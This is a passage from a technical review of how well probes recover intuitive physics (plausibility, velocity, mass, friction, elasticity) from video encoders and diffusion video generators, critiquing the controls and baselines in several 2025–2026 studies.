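A physics engine that stores a ball's direction should use it again when the ball's path breaks. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the axes used by the direction probes with those used by the plausibility probes. Each set of axes spans a *subspace* of the feature space, as two crossing lines span a tabletop. The *principal angles* between two subspaces measure how closely they align. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen. An average of 0 degrees means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, and an average of 90 degrees means that every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other.

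The angle between plausibility and direction averaged 69 to 75 degrees, and the angle between plausibility and speed averaged 80 to 83 degrees. Direction axes captured 7 to 13 per cent of the plausibility subspace, and speed axes captured about 3 per cent or less. Joseph and colleagues take this to rule out reuse.

These overlaps and angles are about what unrelated subspaces would produce. In a 1,024-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/1024 of any given axis, and the cosine of the angle between the subspace and the axis is roughly the square root of that fraction. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3 per cent and the expected angle is 69 degrees. The measured values are 12.9 per cent and 69 degrees. The speed subspace has 28 dimensions, which gives expected values of 2.7 per cent and 80 degrees,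 compared with measured values of 3.0 per cent and 81 degrees. The angle is smaller for direction than for speed only because the direction subspace has more dimensions. Joseph and colleagues compute the same baseline for the overlaps and read the match as a sign that plausibility and direction are separate.

The plausibility and direction readouts are separate, but the network could still compute one from the other. Suppose it has a feature p for the ball's direction before it passes behind a screen, a feature q for its direction afterwards, and a feature m for the size of the difference between them. The network computes m entirely from p and q, but m lies at 90 degrees to both. A large difference means that the ball's path broke, so a plausibility probe will put all its weight on m and have no overlap with p or q. Moving left is no more plausible than moving right, so putting weight on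 direction itself would not help the probe. We should therefore expect no overlap even if the network contains a physics engine.

IntPhys is also poorly suited to testing for reuse, because only some of its violations involve an object's path. A physics engine wouldn't need an object's direction to detect that a cube had become a cone or that an object had vanished in plain view. A better test would disturb the network's representation of direction and check whether it gets worse at judging broken paths but not at judging shape changes. Joseph and colleagues did find that suppressing certain attention heads in the zone harms both the direction and plausibility readouts, which suggests that the two depend on some of the same processing.

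Joseph and colleagues concluded in their February 2026 preprint that the results favour heuristic accounts of intuitive physics. In the abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they drop that claim and argue for distributed, "brain-like" representations rather than compact engine variables. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion better.

### Minimal Video Pairs and the choice of probe

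In *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues probed three generations of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and one video generator on harder clips from IntPhys 2 and *Minimal Video Pairs*. The second is a benchmark by Krojer and others with about 55,000 multiple-choice questions arranged in pairs. In each pair, the same question applies to two nearly identical videos but has different correct answers, so a model that relies on the setting or the wording gets one of the two wrong. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best video-language model of the time scored 40.2 per cent on this benchmark, compared with 92.9 per cent for people and 25 per cent for random guessing.

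Most video encoders can't take a question as input, so Punzo and colleagues kept only the 9,886 clips whose question is, in effect, whether an event is plausible. They removed the text and trained three kinds of probe to label the clips as plausible or implausible: a linear probe, a small multi-layer network (MLP), and an *attentive* probe. The linear probe and the MLP received averaged features. The attentive probe received the features of every block and could compare blocks across space and time.

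On Minimal Video Pairs, the score is *pair consistency*, the share of pairs in which the probe labels both clips correctly. Guessing each label independently at random gets both right in ½ × ½ = 25 per cent of pairs. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores are equally likely to put any of the six pairs of clips on top, and only one pair is correct, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

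These are the results for the best layer of each encoder, in per cent:

| Encoder | Pairs: linear | Pairs: MLP | Pairs: attentive | Scenes: linear | Scenes: MLP | Scenes: attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.7 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 66.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 48.5 | 86.8 | 94.0 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 78.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 42.3 | 70.8 | 94.9 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 60.8 |
| VideoMAE | 37.5 | 64.4 | 92.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 76.5 |
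| VideoMAE-v2 | 37.7 | 66.1 | 91.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 62.7 |

Pair consistency, the share of pairs in which a probe labels both clips correctly, is 49 per cent with a linear probe and 95 per cent with another probe on the same V-JEPA encoder. Most of the linear probe's failures came from giving both clips in a pair the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. Together with its 71.6 per cent accuracy on single clips, the 49 per cent score implies that this happened in about 46 per cent of pairs, and that the probe was wrong on both clips in about 6 per cent. When it gave the two clips different answers, it was right nine times out of ten. Plausibility is linearly readable to some extent, but the difference within a pair is often too small to move a clip across the probe's cut-off.

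The attentive probe's 95 per cent is harder to interpret, because the probe may compute much of the answer itself. It was trained on roughly 5,900 labelled clips from the same sources as the test clips, and its attention layers can compare an object's appearance and position across frames. The difference between encoders also suggests this, since the linear probe scored 11 points higher on V-JEPA than on VideoMAE, but the attentive probe scored only 3 points higher. Training the attentive probe on an encoder with random weights would be one way to test this.

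As a different check, Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe after shuffling the labels within each pair or scene. V-JEPA's pair consistency fell from 95.0 to 10.1 per cent, and its score on IntPhys 2 scenes fell from 66.7 to 13.7. A powerful probe therefore can't score well just from the way the benchmark groups its clips. But this control doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's, because a probe that computed plausibility itself would also need correct labels to train on.

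For a probe that goes by appearance, chance on Minimal Video Pairs is about 10 per cent, not 25, which makes the linear probe's 49 per cent more impressive. After the shuffling, the probe scored 10.1 per cent on pairs but 50.6 per cent on single clips, so it must have given both clips the same answer in about 81 per cent of pairs. This is natural when the clips look almost identical.

### How much depends on the order of frames

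Another set of controls changes the test clips but not the encoder or probe. When Punzo and colleagues replaced each clip with a single repeated frame, V-JEPA's pair consistency with the attentive probe dropped from 95.0 to 10.6 per cent, about the same as with shuffled labels. When they kept all the frames but put them in random order, consistency dropped to 72.1 per cent.

Punzo and colleagues emphasise the drop in accuracy, but with the frames shuffled the probe still classified both clips correctly in 72 per cent of pairs, and in 81 per cent with V-JEPA 2.1. The attentive probe can therefore classify most pairs without the direction of motion. Shuffled frames still show where an object has been, though not which way it was going, and if an object vanishes halfway through a clip, half the frames will lack it in any order. Some of the drop may also come from unfamiliar input rather than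 the loss of physical information, since encoders rarely encounter shuffled video in training.

The results on IntPhys 2 are similar. V-JEPA 2 fell from 78.4 to 54.9 per cent, and V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 60.8. Punzo and colleagues accept that some of this performance may come from cues that don't depend on order. This fits poorly with the Physics Emergence Zone, which Joseph and colleagues linked to the order of events. However, Joseph and colleagues used much simpler clips, from the first IntPhys.

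Comparisons between encoders on IntPhys 2 are unreliable because the test set has only 51 scenes, so a single scene changes a score by about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2 got 40 scenes right and VideoMAE got 39. In an earlier version of their paper, Punzo and colleagues reported the highest score, 66.7 per cent, for V-JEPA 2.1 and only 15.7 per cent for VideoMAE-v2, which they attributed to unstable training of the probe.

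The depth at which plausibility is easiest to decode also depends on the benchmark. With the MLP probe on V-JEPA, the IntPhys 2 score rose from 15.7 per cent a quarter of the way into the encoder to 45.1 per cent at the halfway point. This is consistent with a jump at one third of the depth, although Punzo and colleagues tested only four depths. On Minimal Video Pairs, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 scored highest at the final layer, so the decline toward the output that Joseph and colleagues found is not general.

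### Readable camera motion, unreadable plausibility

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), including Joseph, reach a more negative conclusion about V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 in *What, Where, and How*. They trained linear classifiers on averaged features and scored them by AUC. For plausibility, AUC is the share of all pairs of one possible and one impossible clip that the classifier ranks correctly, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Fifteen classifiers for camera motion, such as panning left or zooming in, had average AUCs of 90 to 94 per cent. For plausibility on IntPhys 2, the AUCs were between about 43 and 54 per cent, depending on the encoder and the kind of violation. They conclude that the encoders represent camera motion well but lack a robust representation of intuitive physics.

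A camera pan shifts every block in the picture, so its effect survives averaging over blocks. An object passing through a wall affects only a few of the thousands of blocks, for a few frames, so averaging dilutes its effect. The gap between the two results therefore depends partly on how much of the picture an event takes up.

Two other linear probes scored higher on the same benchmark, both using V-JEPA 2. Punzo and colleagues classified 58.8 per cent of clips correctly, and Hristov and colleagues classified 57.9 per cent (95 per cent interval 54 to 62) on a set that included recoloured and darkened versions. In Hristov and colleagues' test, VideoMAE-v2 scored 49.2 per cent, and simple statistics of colour and frame-to-frame change scored 50.0. On the unaltered clips alone, V-JEPA 2 scored 54.8 per cent, and its lead over the simple statistics was too small to be certain. The features encode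 plausibility weakly compared with appearance. A linear probe identified which of the four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received 97.7 per cent of the time.

Musa and colleagues' scores may be lower still because of how they divided the clips. They used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, and they don't report keeping the four clips of each scene together, as the other two teams did. Each clip looks almost the same as the other three from its scene, of which one has the same label and two have the opposite label. If the split was random, the training set would contain, on average, 0.7 clips from a test clip's scene with the same label and 1.4 with the opposite label. A classifier that relies on recognising the scene would therefore tend to give the wrong answer. This would push scores below 50 per cent, where many of theirs are.

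There are also signs that the fitting went wrong. For all violations together, the classifier on V-JEPA 2 Large had an AUC of 25.8 per cent on its own training clips. Reversing its answers would have given 74.2, so a properly fitted and scored classifier should not have an AUC this low. For solidity and permanence, the classifier on V-JEPA 2 Giant had an AUC of 50.0 in both training and validation, as it would if it had given every clip the same score. These results can't show that the information is missing from the features.

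The choice of metric makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose a probe gives the possible clips of one scene plausibility scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and the impossible ones 0.6 and 0.5. In a darker scene, the possible clips get 0.4 and 0.3, and the impossible ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both scenes count as correct under Punzo and colleagues' rule, because the possible clips outscore the impossible ones within each scene. But across the two scenes, the possible clips score higher in only 12 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUC is 75 per cent. If 51 scenes followed this pattern, with all the scores in each scene below those in the one before, the scene score would still be 100 per cent, but the AUC would be 51 per cent. The real data show a milder version of this effect. The linear probe on V-JEPA 2 classified 58.8 per cent of clips correctly, not far above chance, but ranked 41.2 per cent of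 scenes correctly, about two and a half times the chance level.

The remaining differences come from the videos and the probes. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 classify 85 to 95 per cent of clips correctly on IntPhys but only about 58 per cent on the harder scenes of IntPhys 2. An attentive probe raises accuracy on those harder scenes to 82.8 per cent. Some of the 24-point gain must come from information that averaging had diluted, and some may come from the probe's ability to compare frames, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

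## Probing video generators during denoising

Video generators are harder to probe than encoders such as V-JEPA. An encoder produces its features in one pass, but a diffusion generator's features change at every denoising step. To probe for physics, researchers need clips whose physics they know, such as the possible and impossible clips of IntPhys. But the generator didn't make those clips, so there are no denoising steps to record for them.

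### Running the sampler backwards

To make a video, a flow model such as Wan moves a latent from pure noise at time 0 to clean video at time 1. At each step a transformer, a stack of about 30 layers called *blocks*, computes the velocity, the direction from noise to video, from the current latent. The sampler then follows that direction for a short time:

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + Δt · v_θ(Z_k, t_k).

Here Z_k and t_k are the latent and the time after k steps, Δt is the length of a step, and v_θ is the velocity that the transformer computes with its learned weights θ. With 100 equal steps, Δt is 0.01. This rule is called Euler's method. It is deterministic, so each sample of starting noise leads to one video along one path.

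In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues recover such a path for a real clip. They compress the clip to get its clean latent and then run the sampler backwards. Undoing a step exactly would mean solving

Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v_θ(Z_k, t_k),

in which the unknown Z_k appears on both sides, so every step would need several rounds of guessing. The researchers instead use the velocity at the latent they already have:

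Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v_θ(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1}).

Running the sampler backwards from a video to noise takes one pass through the transformer per step, and the output of every block is recorded. Running it forwards from the recovered noise rebuilds the original video with minor artefacts.

The shortcut introduces a small error at every step. Suppose the latent is a single number and the velocity always equals that number. A forward step of length 0.1 takes 2 to 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2. The reverse step gives 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.98, which misses the starting point by 0.02. With a step of 0.05, the miss is only 0.005, a quarter as large, but the path needs twice as many steps, so the total error is about half. Esmati and colleagues derive the general rule. By the time the reverse path reaches the noise, it differs from the exact reverse by at most about

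h · M · (e^L − 1)/L,

where h is the step length, M is the fastest rate at which the velocity changes along the path, and L measures how strongly the velocity responds to a change in the latent.

### Plausibility in the generator's blocks

Esmati and colleagues applied the method to the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan (Wan-1.3B) and the two-billion-parameter versions of CogVideoX and LTX-Video. They used 100 reverse steps, averaged each block's features over the whole clip, and trained a linear probe on each block to label clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as plausible or implausible. Halfway between noise and clean video, the probes on Wan-1.3B averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2 Large. All three generators had higher average accuracy than the four encoders tested, which were two sizes each of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

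These averages cover all blocks, which lowers V-JEPA 2's score because its early layers perform near chance on IntPhys. An encoder that scores 50 per cent in the first third of its layers and 85 per cent in the rest would average only 73 per cent. Wan's best block reached 88.9 per cent, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2 after the jump. The averages therefore suggest that plausibility can be read from a larger share of a generator's layers, but not that it can be read more accurately from the best one. Wan's 88.9 per cent is probably a little high, since it is the highest of 30 scores on a test set of only 144 clips (40 per cent of the labelled IntPhys clips) and will be partly luck.

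The best blocks lie at intermediate to late depth. In this table, the width is the number of features per token, and the last two columns are the R² of probes for a different set of clips, which show a thrown ball:

| Generator | Blocks | Best block for plausibility | Width | Initial position | Initial velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-1.3B | 30 | 22 | 1,536 | at least 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | 1,920 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
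| LTX-Video 2B | 28 | 17 | 2,048 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |

The generator may not depend on a block even if plausibility is easy to read from it. Noise injected into one block at a time usually did the most damage in earlier blocks.

Each generator's best block scored above 76 per cent at every noise level except the completely clean end. The high scores near time 0 are less remarkable than they would be with ordinary noise, which contains no video. The recovered noise used here must still contain the whole clip, because the sampler can rebuild the clip from it. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) studied a similar reverse procedure for images and found that the recovered noise keeps visible traces of the picture, with too little variation in plain areas such as a clear sky. It reports the same pattern in flow models.

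The ranking of generators and encoders also depends on the probe. Punzo and colleagues probed the 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video. Its pair consistency on Minimal Video Pairs was 50.6 per cent with a linear probe, slightly above every encoder's, but 84.2 per cent with an attentive probe, below every encoder's. On IntPhys 2 scenes, it was close to the best encoder with the linear probe, at 49.0 per cent, and last with the attentive probe, at 43.1 per cent. LTX-Video also had more chances at a high score, because the researchers chose its best result from four depths at ten noise levels and each encoder's from only four depths. A linear probe on averaged features, the kind that Esmati and colleagues used, seems to favour generators most.

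### Why the input latents score at chance

When Esmati and colleagues probed the clean latents before any pass through the transformer, accuracy was 50 per cent in every category. They conclude that the transformer constructs the physical signal rather than inheriting it from the input. However, a linear probe of the latents was almost certain to score 50 per cent on IntPhys.

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro et al., 2018) builds each of the benchmark's sets of four clips by combining two beginnings with two endings. For example, if a scene can begin and end with either one ball or two, the number of balls stays the same in the two possible clips and changes in the two impossible ones. Together, the possible clips contain exactly the same frames as the impossible ones. A linear probe on the frames gives each frame a score and adds the scores up. If the one-ball and two-ball beginnings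 score 1 and 2, and the one-ball and two-ball endings score 3 and 5, the possible clips score 4 and 7 and the impossible ones 6 and 5. Both pairs total 11, and the totals would match for any other scores. The two classes therefore always have the same average score, which leaves no difference for training to pick up.

Each latent covers only a few successive frames, so almost the same argument applies to them. To detect the violation, a readout has to compare the beginning with the end, which a weighted sum can't do. A transformer can make this comparison because its blocks combine information from different frames. The latents may already contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. This explanation doesn't cover InfLevel, whose clips are not made this way.

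In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) measured how much each part of Wan's clean latents changes from one frame to the next, a calculation that needs no training, and gave the results to a linear readout. The readout picked the impossible clip in 78 per cent of IntPhys pairs. The impossible change happens in plain view in half of the benchmark's scenarios and behind a screen in the other half. Frame-to-frame change can expose a ball that appears in plain view but not one that appears behind a screen, so a readout that caught every visible change and guessed the rest would be right in 75 per cent of pairs.

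Wan's blocks probably contain more than this. On a test set with equal numbers of visible and hidden changes, a probe that got all the visible ones right would still need to get about 78 per cent of the hidden ones right to reach 88.9 per cent overall. But Wan may not have learned to make those comparisons, since even a transformer with random weights mixes information across frames. An untrained copy of Wan, with the same blocks and the same averaging, would be a fairer baseline.

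Ghorbani also questions the claim, in the subtitle of Esmati and colleagues' paper, that video generators "know more than they show". At every step, a flow model's velocity implies an estimate of the finished video:

estimated clean latent = Z_t + (1 − t) · v_θ(Z_t, t).

The transformer computes this estimate from its own features and the noisy latent, so the estimate can't contain information that is in neither of them. It may contain all of their information in a form that is harder to read. If a probe does better on the features than on the estimate, this shows that the information is easier to read from the features, but not that the estimate lacks it.

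He tested this on generators of human movement, which output the positions of a figure's joints, so he could calculate physical quantities from every estimate. He tuned the readouts of the estimate as carefully as those of the features. Adding a layer's features to the estimate then improved predictions of the figure's balance, and of whether it was off the ground, by at most 0.01. The one exception was how fast a jumping figure falls, where the features added about 0.08 to R² a fifth of the way through denoising. That advantage faded as predictions from the estimate alone caught up. These generators therefore briefly hold a little physical information that their output doesn't yet show. Running the same comparison on Wan would test whether this is also true for video.

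### The thrown ball

A model can classify a clip as possible or impossible without representing velocity, so Esmati and colleagues also probed for physical quantities. They used simulated clips by Kang and others in which a ball is thrown from a known position at a known velocity and falls under gravity. They trained a linear probe on each block's features at the midpoint of the path and reported the best one. As the table shows, the probes recovered the initial position almost perfectly from all three generators, and the initial velocity almost perfectly from two. For Wan-1.3B, the R² for velocity was 0.88, so the typical error was about a third of the spread in velocities. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE scored between 0.99 and 1.

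Esmati and colleagues take these results to mean that the generators encode the specific initial conditions of a flight, not just whether it looks plausible. Velocity is clearly decodable, but they compare the generators only with the two trained encoders. They don't report how well position or velocity can be decoded from pixels, input latents or an untrained network. Without such a baseline, the probes can't show that the generators learned anything about velocity.

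The missing baseline matters because the network receives the whole flight. Suppose the ball starts at pixel 20 and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame, for 81 frames. Nothing pushes it sideways, so its average horizontal position is 20 + 40 × 4 = 180. Subtracting the starting position and dividing by 40 gives 4, the initial horizontal velocity. The camera is fixed, so a linear probe on raw pixels could do this calculation, as it could for the ball in the row of ten pixels. The calculation doesn't involve gravity or the order of the frames after the first.

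A baseline probe on raw latents averaged over the whole picture would probably fail even if the latents encoded the ball's velocity, because averaging would discard the ball's position. A proper comparison would include a probe on the latents before averaging and another on the averaged features of an untrained transformer, which receives each token's position and may preserve some of that information in the average. If either probe reached an R² of 0.99, the result would reflect the simplicity of the clips. If both fell well short, the velocity signal would probably come from training.

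Ghorbani describes experiments in which Kneifl and others (2026) added noise to simulated videos and compared a generator's features with its noisy input latents. Speed, momentum and gravity were all easier to read from the features. As the noise decreased, the features kept their advantage for gravity, but the speed of a rolling object could eventually be read from the latents alone. We should therefore expect a high score for velocity on clean clips even if the generator contributes little. The result for gravity is more interesting, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three frames.

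Esmati and colleagues suggest that Wan-1.3B has the weakest velocity readout and the strongest plausibility readout because its features are the narrowest, so they may keep the broad course of events but lose fine detail. They call the trend suggestive, since it rests on three generators that differ in many other ways. On IntPhys 2, however, LTX-Video did best, though its features are the widest of the three.

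### Twenty steps or a hundred

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that probe accuracy on Wan-1.3B depends on the number of reverse steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still rebuilt the video with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical signal belongs to the exact path that the model would follow with infinitely small steps. They argue that coarse steps can end near the right place but pass through latents that are not on that path.

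A simpler explanation, which requires no special link between physics and the path, is that numerical error spoils the features. Under the bound above, steps five times as long allow an error five times as large. The difference between a possible and an impossible clip is small compared with everything else in a latent, so an error that barely changes the picture could still obscure that difference.

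The evidence so far fits both explanations. Both predict that more steps will help. In another test, the researchers kept 20 steps but switched to Heun's method, which averages the velocities at the two ends of each step. This restored part of the accuracy, as both explanations also predict. *Taming Rectified Flow for Inversion and Editing* (2024) shows why the switch should help, using a related method that reduces the error per step from order h² to order h³, where h is the step size. Heun's method also needs about two passes through the transformer per step, so 20 of its steps take about as much compute as 40 ordinary ones.

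Separating the explanations requires latents that are off the path but free of numerical error, which can be made by mixing the clean latent with fresh random noise. Such a mixture is almost never on the path that leads to that video, but the generator is trained on exactly these mixtures, so its features should be reliable. If the physical information is present only on the path, a probe should do badly on the mixtures. If numerical error was the problem, the probe should do about as well as it does with 100 reverse steps, at least at moderate noise levels, where the noise doesn't obscure the video. The test would have to use the same clips, generator and probe for both methods.

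A variation would replace only part of the path. For plain areas of an image, Staniszewski and colleagues traced most of the error to the first tenth of the reverse steps. When they replaced those steps with added noise, the recovered noise looked more like real noise and the images could still be reconstructed intact. If the same change restored the probe's performance at 20 steps, the physical information would be very unlikely to depend on the exact path.

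### Adding noise directly

In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tested whether the features of CogVideoX-2B predict how people rate a video's physical common sense. They used about 4,500 generated videos that people had already rated. They compressed each video into latents, added noise at one of three levels, passed the result through the transformer once, and trained linear probes on the features from five of its blocks. The best AUC was 0.638 (chance is 0.5), at block 10 and the highest noise level, compared with 0.537 for the noisy latents themselves.

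Esmati and colleagues object that random noise takes the latents off the generator's path. The lower scores aren't enough to tell whether they are right, because the videos are so different. An IntPhys pair is identical up to a single clean violation, whereas Tang and colleagues' videos vary in content and style, often contain several faults, and have labels that depend on human judgement. In the same generator, Tang and colleagues found the signal strongest a third of the way through, while Esmati and colleagues found it strongest at block 21 of 30, so their probes may well be detecting different things.

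Tang and colleagues' probe could be detecting which generator made a video, since some generators make more physical mistakes than others. To test this, they trained separate probes on the output of each of seven generators. The AUCs ranged from 0.534 to 0.712, so some signal remained. But when they trained a probe on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, the average AUC dropped from 0.611 to 0.538. A general representation of physical plausibility should transfer better. The probes seem to rely largely on faults typical of each generator, which may or may not be physical. Tang and colleagues also removed the part of the features that varied with a score for how well a video matches its prompt, and the AUC hardly changed, though they acknowledge that this is only a rough control for visual quality.

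A generator's denoising error predicts the ratings less well than a network trained on its features does. Tang and colleagues trained a small verifier network to predict the ratings from CogVideoX-2B's features, and it reached an AUC of 0.684. On the same videos, the denoising error, which Yuan and colleagues use as a measure of surprise, reached 0.554. The figures were 0.660 and 0.488 for CogVideoX-5B, and 0.657 and 0.627 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan. In at least the two CogVideoX models, a trained verifier can extract information about plausibility that has little effect on how well the model denoises a clip.

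Tang and colleagues used the verifier while CogVideoX-2B generated new videos. They started four versions of each video, dropped the two with the lowest scores partway through, and later dropped one more. On a benchmark of physical phenomena, the surviving videos scored 0.515, the same as finishing all four versions and picking the best. Dropping versions at random gave 0.490. For CogVideoX-5B, selection made almost no difference, but adjusting the latents during denoising to raise the verifier's score improved the result from 0.363 to 0.496. That improvement doesn't show that the generator uses a representation of physics, because the adjustments came from a verifier trained on human ratings.

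## Mass, friction and elasticity, and the controls that expose shortcuts

Two frames are enough to show how fast a box is moving. Its friction with the floor shows only in how quickly the box slows down, which takes at least three frames to measure, and its elasticity shows only when it bounces. Mass is harder to infer because it often doesn't affect the motion. Without air resistance, heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. They also slow down at the same rate on the same surface, since a box twice as heavy meets twice the friction force. Motion reveals mass only when the object interacts with something, such as a spring that holds it up or another object that hits it.

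Appearance often gives a probe an easier way to predict a physical quantity. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski et al., 2026) probed three video generators for the momentum of colliding balls, which is mass times velocity. But a ball's mass in the simulation depends on its size, so a probe can infer mass from how large the ball looks. When the researchers changed the scene, the probes for momentum and radius performed worst.

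Real footage has the same problem. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, used Physics 101, a collection of laboratory videos of 101 objects with known masses. Classifiers had to decide which of two unfamiliar objects was heavier, using either V-JEPA 2's features of the video or the features of a single frame from DINOv2, an image encoder. These are the AUCs, for which guessing would score 0.5:

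| What the object does | V-JEPA 2, video | DINOv2, one frame | Volume alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs from a spring | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| Slides down a ramp | 0.727 | 0.817 | 0.733 |
| Falls | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.531 |

V-JEPA 2 did best at predicting mass in the spring clips, where a heavier object stretches the spring further. For sliding and falling objects, whose mass has little effect on their motion, one still frame predicted mass better than the whole video. A still frame contains no motion, so the classifier must have relied on the objects' appearance. The spring result isn't purely about motion either, because a single frame can show how far the spring has stretched.

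### Elasticity, viscosity and friction in PhysVid

Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, built a dataset called PhysVid for three properties that no single frame shows: the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a liquid and the friction of a sliding object. For each property, they simulated 10,000 training videos and two test sets of 1,000. The familiar set has the same range of cameras, colours and starting conditions as the training videos, while the shifted set has different ones. In the shifted elasticity videos, for example, the camera is lower and films from other sides, the balls are blue instead of red, green or yellow, and they drop from greater heights. A third test set has 100 real videos.

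To check that the videos contain the answer, the researchers wrote a conventional vision program for each property, which they call an oracle. For elasticity, the program tracks the ball's height and uses the relation

e = (speed after impact) / (speed before impact) = √(bounce height / drop height).

A ball that falls 40 centimetres and bounces back to 10 has an elasticity of √(10/40) = 0.5. The program can measure both heights in pixels, because a distant camera shrinks them by about the same factor. In practice, a small network estimates elasticity from the tracked heights, because picking out the exact peak of a bounce is unreliable.

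For viscosity, the program divides the puddle's area in each frame by its area when the liquid first touches the ground. If this ratio grows at a rate k, the estimate is 1/k, because thick liquids spread slowly. For friction, the program converts the object's path to a top-down view and fits the curve x = αt² + βt + c. The object's deceleration is |2α|, and the friction coefficient is |2α|/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A box that slows by 0.98 metres per second every second therefore has a friction coefficient of 0.1.

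Zhan and colleagues then trained readouts on two frozen models, V-JEPA 2 and the diffusion generator DynamiCrafter. Each readout uses attention to collect information from the features of many layers, and a small network turns the result into an estimate. The scores are correlations between estimated and true values, so a readout can be off by a constant factor without losing anything:

| Property | Method | Familiar | Shifted | Real |
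|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Elasticity | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Elasticity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Viscosity | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Friction | Oracle | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
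| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

On familiar videos, all three properties are decodable from both models. The study didn't train the same readout on raw pixels or an untrained network, so these scores can't show whether the models' training contributed. The drop in the readouts' accuracy on shifted videos is more informative. The oracles stay accurate because a ratio of heights hardly depends on the camera's position or the ball's colour, so the readouts must be relying partly on features that do depend on such details.

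Comparing elasticity between two clips was much easier than estimating it from one. When both clips had the same viewpoint, a readout from V-JEPA 2 identified the more elastic ball with an AUC of 1.00 on shifted videos and 0.99 on real ones. From a shared viewpoint, the ball that bounces higher in the picture is usually the more elastic one, so the readout doesn't need to correct for the camera.

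Neither model did well on friction in real videos, with correlations of 0.21 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.25 for DynamiCrafter. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the readouts relied on the grid drawn on the simulated floor, which real floors lack, and that estimating friction involves perspective and changes of speed. Another possible reason is that many of the real friction coefficients were above the readouts' training range. The simulated coefficients ran from 0 to 0.2, and the real ones from 0.105 to 0.544.

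After further training on real videos with other objects and surfaces, the readouts' correlations rose to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for DynamiCrafter. The frozen features therefore contain information that predicts friction in real videos, but that information may not come from motion. The training surfaces included a red towel and the test surfaces a grey one, so a readout could have learned to associate towels with high friction. The test had only two objects and three surfaces, so a few such associations could account for much of the correlation. Language models that accept video seem to use similar associations to estimate the viscosity of liquids. Gemini 2.5 Pro's viscosity estimates had a correlation of −0.06 with the true values on familiar simulated videos but 0.60 on real ones, where it could recognise maple syrup and infer that the liquid was thick.

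### Two collisions and a third that stops at contact

Mehta and Baviskar designed CALIPER so that an object's appearance carries no information about its mass or friction. In each of 2,000 simulated episodes, a puck of fixed mass hits a box. The simulator picks the box's mass (0.15 to 0.75 kilograms) and friction coefficient (0.12 to 0.32) independently of its size, shape and colour. Two *calibration* clips show complete collisions, one with the puck moving at 0.45 metres per second and the other at 0.75. A third clip has a new puck speed and ends at the moment of contact. The task is to predict how far the box will slide.

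A linear regression predicts the logarithm of the distance from a frozen encoder's features for each clip and the puck's speed in the third collision. The puck's speed alone gives an R² of about 0.52, because faster pucks push boxes farther. Adding the third clip doesn't improve the prediction, which confirms that the box's appearance doesn't reveal how far it will move.

Mehta and Baviskar also ran a *swap* control, in which the regression receives the calibration clips of a different box. Any accuracy that remains after the swap can't come from how the tested box behaved. They ran everything in two kinds of scene. In the fixed scene, the camera, lighting and floor never change and the table is otherwise empty. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two distracting objects change from clip to clip.

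The encoders include three that process one frame at a time: VC-1 and R3M, which developers made for robots, and DINOv2. For comparison, the researchers used a network with random weights, the raw pixels, and *frame differences*, which they get by subtracting one frame from another. The table gives the R² with the box's own calibration clips and with swapped ones:

| Representation | Fixed scene | Varied scene | Varied scene, swapped clips | Typical miss in varied scene (mm) |
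|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.470 | 4.0 |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 0.473 | 5.7 |
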